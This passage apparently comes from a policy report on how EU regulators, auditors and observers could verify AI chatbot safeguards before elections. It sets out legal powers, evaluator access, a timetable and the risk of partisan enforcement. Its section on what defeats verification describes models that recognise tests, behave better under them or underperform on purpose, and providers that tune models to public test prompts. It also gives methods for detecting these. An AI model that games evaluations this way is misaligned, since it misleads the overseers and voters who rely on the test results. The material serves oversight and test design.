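The Commission also has faster powers over designated services. Under Article 69 it can inspect a company's premises, and under Article 72 it can order access to databases and algorithms, demand explanations, and make the company retain documents. If a retention order issued before an election covered the records of flagged accounts, investigators in November could still see what an operator had asked for in August. An order to keep every user's political conversations would be much harder to reconcile with privacy law.

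### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives regulators direct access to the most capable models, including those of companies whose chatbots are not designated services. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

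Under the Act's evaluation clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model only to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can also prompt an investigation, so a group that finds a serious election-related flaw in a model might do well to inform the panel as well as the company.

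*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the practical rules. The European Commission can demand access to the source code and the model's weights, and any access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluation, so that the provider cannot learn the private prompts and prepare the next model for them.

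A planted campaign, by contrast, requires logging to stay on, because the detection team can't find it otherwise. The regulation concerns access to models, and it is unclear whether the AI Office could use it to test a monitoring team without warning. The office could ask providers to agree to such tests, or the Commission could add them to the next version of the Code.

Fines come too late to protect a vote that is only weeks away. A provider gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage to the public interest. It can even keep a model off the market. Blocking a popular chatbot a week before an election would look like interference to many voters, but disabling one feature, such as cloning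 the voices of candidates and election officials, would be easier to justify.

### Access for independent evaluators

Companies that signed the Code also promise to give access to people outside government. They must have qualified outsiders evaluate each model for every systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. After release, Measure 3.5 requires them to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access.

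- The most capable public version of the model.
- The version with the fewest safeguards.
- The model's written reasoning, where it exists.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company for its finances, operations or management, and the company does not control its conclusions.

Under the Code, the company may not train its models on these evaluators' prompts or the answers without permission. It may not take legal action against evaluators or block their accounts for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided they follow rules such as not misusing personal data and not using their findings as a threat. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

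Thirty business days is six weeks, which is too long near an election. If an evaluator reports a flaw five weeks before the vote, the company can keep it from the public until the vote is over. The right delay depends on the flaw. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the evaluator should be able to warn voters the same day, because the warning doesn't help anyone misuse the model. A method for getting past the filters on cloned voices should stay private until the company has fixed the flaw, but the election authority should hear about it immediately. Signatories could add both rules to their disclosure procedures, since the Code sets only a maximum delay.

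The access promise has gaps. The company chooses the evaluators by its own published criteria, and it can skip the outside evaluation before release if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. If the company skips the evaluation, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

For elections, the criteria for choosing evaluators matter as much as how many there are. An expert on persuasion may never have seen an official polling notice. The published criteria should include experience in running or observing elections and native fluency in the languages voters use.

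### What defeats verification

A company can tune its model to a known test, deliberately or because the prompts end up in its training data. The best protection is to write one large set of prompts and divide it at random into a public half and a private half. The halves are equally difficult, so the model should score about the same on both. If it refuses 99% of the harmful prompts in the public half but only 93% in the private half, and each half has several hundred prompts, the most likely explanation is that the company has tuned it to the public ones.

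Unless logging is off, the provider has a copy of a private test prompt once a tester uses it, so testers should replace some of the prompts in every round. Evaluators can also put a unique string of characters in their test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This prevents accidental training on the tests but does not stop a dishonest company from training on them deliberately.

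Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of risk and requires testers to minimise the chance that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. Election tests can be easy to recognise from clues such as invented candidates, simulated social networks and a request in the first message to suppress turnout.

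Testers can measure whether a model behaves differently under testing by sending the same request in the usual test environment and in a realistic project with ordinary files and typing errors. If the model helps with 2% of harmful requests in the test environment and 8% in the realistic project, the lower figure is a poor guide to real use. Access to the model's reasoning also helps, because it sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test. Sampled logs of real conversations are the best check, because the users were not testers.

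An unannounced model update can make a correct result outdated. The Code lets a company skip parts of the assessment for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The March 2025 update that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive might well have met that condition if none of the benchmarks measured persuasion.

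The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, published in November 2026, proposes a partial remedy for platforms. Under the draft, they should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election and keep a record of changes to their recommender systems in the six months before the vote. A similar record for chatbots would cover the model, its system prompt, its filters and its search sources.

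Outsiders can look for unannounced changes to a model by running a small test every week. Suppose a model normally fails 1% of a set of 200 prompts, and an update raises the rate to 5%. A tester who raises the alarm at six or more failures would detect the change in the first week about 94% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than one week in 50.

An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The EU's audit rules limit this conflict of interest by barring firms that also provide certain other services to the company, including tests of how well its content moderation works, but they do not stop the company from replacing a critical auditor. Paid auditors can still be firm, as FTI was with X and more recently with Pornhub, which it rated non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

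It would be better for companies to pay into a common fund that pays auditors, with the regulator appointing them for fixed terms. The AI Act already lets the Commission choose its own experts. Before appointing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

Independent experts are scarce, partly because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. An election test also needs local knowledge that technical firms rarely have. The EU's audit rules allow several organisations to share an audit, so a security company could test a coding agent while a university and former election officials check answers in the local language. The Commission can also keep a standing list of experts so that it doesn't need a new search before every vote. Smaller countries could share the technical tests and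 write only the prompts about their own election rules.

### A timetable for one election

Most of these checks take weeks, so they have to begin long before the campaign. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed votes in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and gave a "sobering picture" of the Act's effectiveness. A schedule for a national election might look like this.

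| Time | What the provider does | What the regulator and outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | Names a contact and publishes criteria for evaluators | Agree the test protocol, appoint evaluators and apply for data |
| 6 months before | Runs the full red-team exercise and starts a record of changes | Begin private tests and check the safeguard-free version |
| 3 months before | Fixes failures and retests | Repeat the failed tests with new prompts; start the first planted campaign |
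| 1 month before | Avoids major updates, or retests before each one | Run private prompts weekly and check answers on voting rules daily |
| Last week | Keeps reviewers on duty around the clock | Send urgent errors straight to the provider and publish corrections |
| 1 month after | Reports on what it detected, missed and wrongly blocked | Review sampled logs and compare them with the earlier tests |
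| 3 months after | Publishes a list of changes for the next election | Publish the used prompts and the results of the planted campaigns |

The one-month deadline for the provider's report after the vote matches the Commission's draft guidelines, which would give platforms 30 days to explain how they reduced the risks and would require a public version. The other deadlines are suggestions, and a snap election would shorten them. Countries where the government can call an early vote need a permanent set of tests, to which they add only the candidates and local rules.

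The freeze on major updates needs an exception for urgent repairs. If a provider finds that its chatbot gives the wrong polling hours, it should fix the error that day and retest afterwards.

### When the regulator's boss is a candidate

A government seeking re-election has a personal stake in the results of election-related AI tests, which it doesn't have in most areas of regulation. A minister who controls the regulator could order tests for AI-generated criticism of the governing party and ignore attacks on the opposition, or announce an investigation of an unfriendly company a week before the vote.

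This can happen without any abuse of power. When the European Commission published its election guidelines in April 2024, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was the lead candidate of the centre-right European People's Party in that June's European elections. Nothing in the guidelines favoured that party, but other parties could reasonably have wanted someone outside the Commission to judge compliance during the campaign.

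Vague rules increase the danger of partisan enforcement. The EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that categories such as negative effects on the integrity of elections are subjective enough to invite the politicisation of the Digital Services Act. The Commission describes its draft revision as content-neutral and says it contains no request to delete lawful posts. That helps, but a regulator can also be partisan in choosing what to test.

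Logs are the most sensitive evidence. A regulator who reads a sample of election conversations might learn which voters are undecided and what worries them, information a governing party would want. Government staff should therefore not see the conversations. Independent reviewers could read them on the provider's premises, with names removed, and report only totals and confirmed cases of misuse.

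Four kinds of body could do the checking.

| Body | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral court | Can issue binding orders within hours | Has few technical staff and may be judging its own rules | Settling disputes and ordering urgent corrections |
| Independent agency | Has legal powers and permanent staff | The government may control its budget and appointments | Setting the protocol and appointing testers |
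| Accredited auditors | Have technical skill and can handle confidential access | Depend on fees and tend to be cautious | Testing the safeguard-free version, reading logs and planting campaigns |
| Observer groups | Know the local politics and can publish freely | Have no special access, and their donors may make them look partisan | Testing the public product and checking the regulator's choices |

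Brazil's electoral court can act quickly, unlike the others, but it wrote the chatbot rule and would also decide whether a company had broken it. Courts are not completely separate from politics either. Brazil's president appoints two of that court's seven judges from lists drawn up by the Supreme Court.

Agencies vary widely in how independent they are from government. The Digital Services Act requires the national regulators that enforce it to act independently and take no instructions from other authorities, but a law cannot guarantee that a government will fund them properly. Accredited auditors would also depend on the government if a ministry accredited them.

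Dividing the work of verification is safer than looking for one body that everybody trusts. An independent agency could set the protocol, auditors whom the company cannot dismiss could run confidential tests, and a court could hear complaints. Observer groups would run their own tests in public. If the agency reported no problems with a chatbot that observers had caught inventing a scandal about an opposition candidate, journalists would notice the contradiction.

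The agency should also choose its tests before it knows how the campaign will go. Six months before the vote, it could publish a hash of its private prompts, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal them. After the election, it would publish the prompts so that anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed them to embarrass one side. Prompts about new rules or candidates who enter late would need a separate, dated hash.

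A hash does not prevent the agency from writing one-sided prompts at the start. To reduce that risk, every party in parliament could submit the same number of prompts, with a share reserved for parties without seats. The agency would then test a matching version of each prompt for every main candidate.
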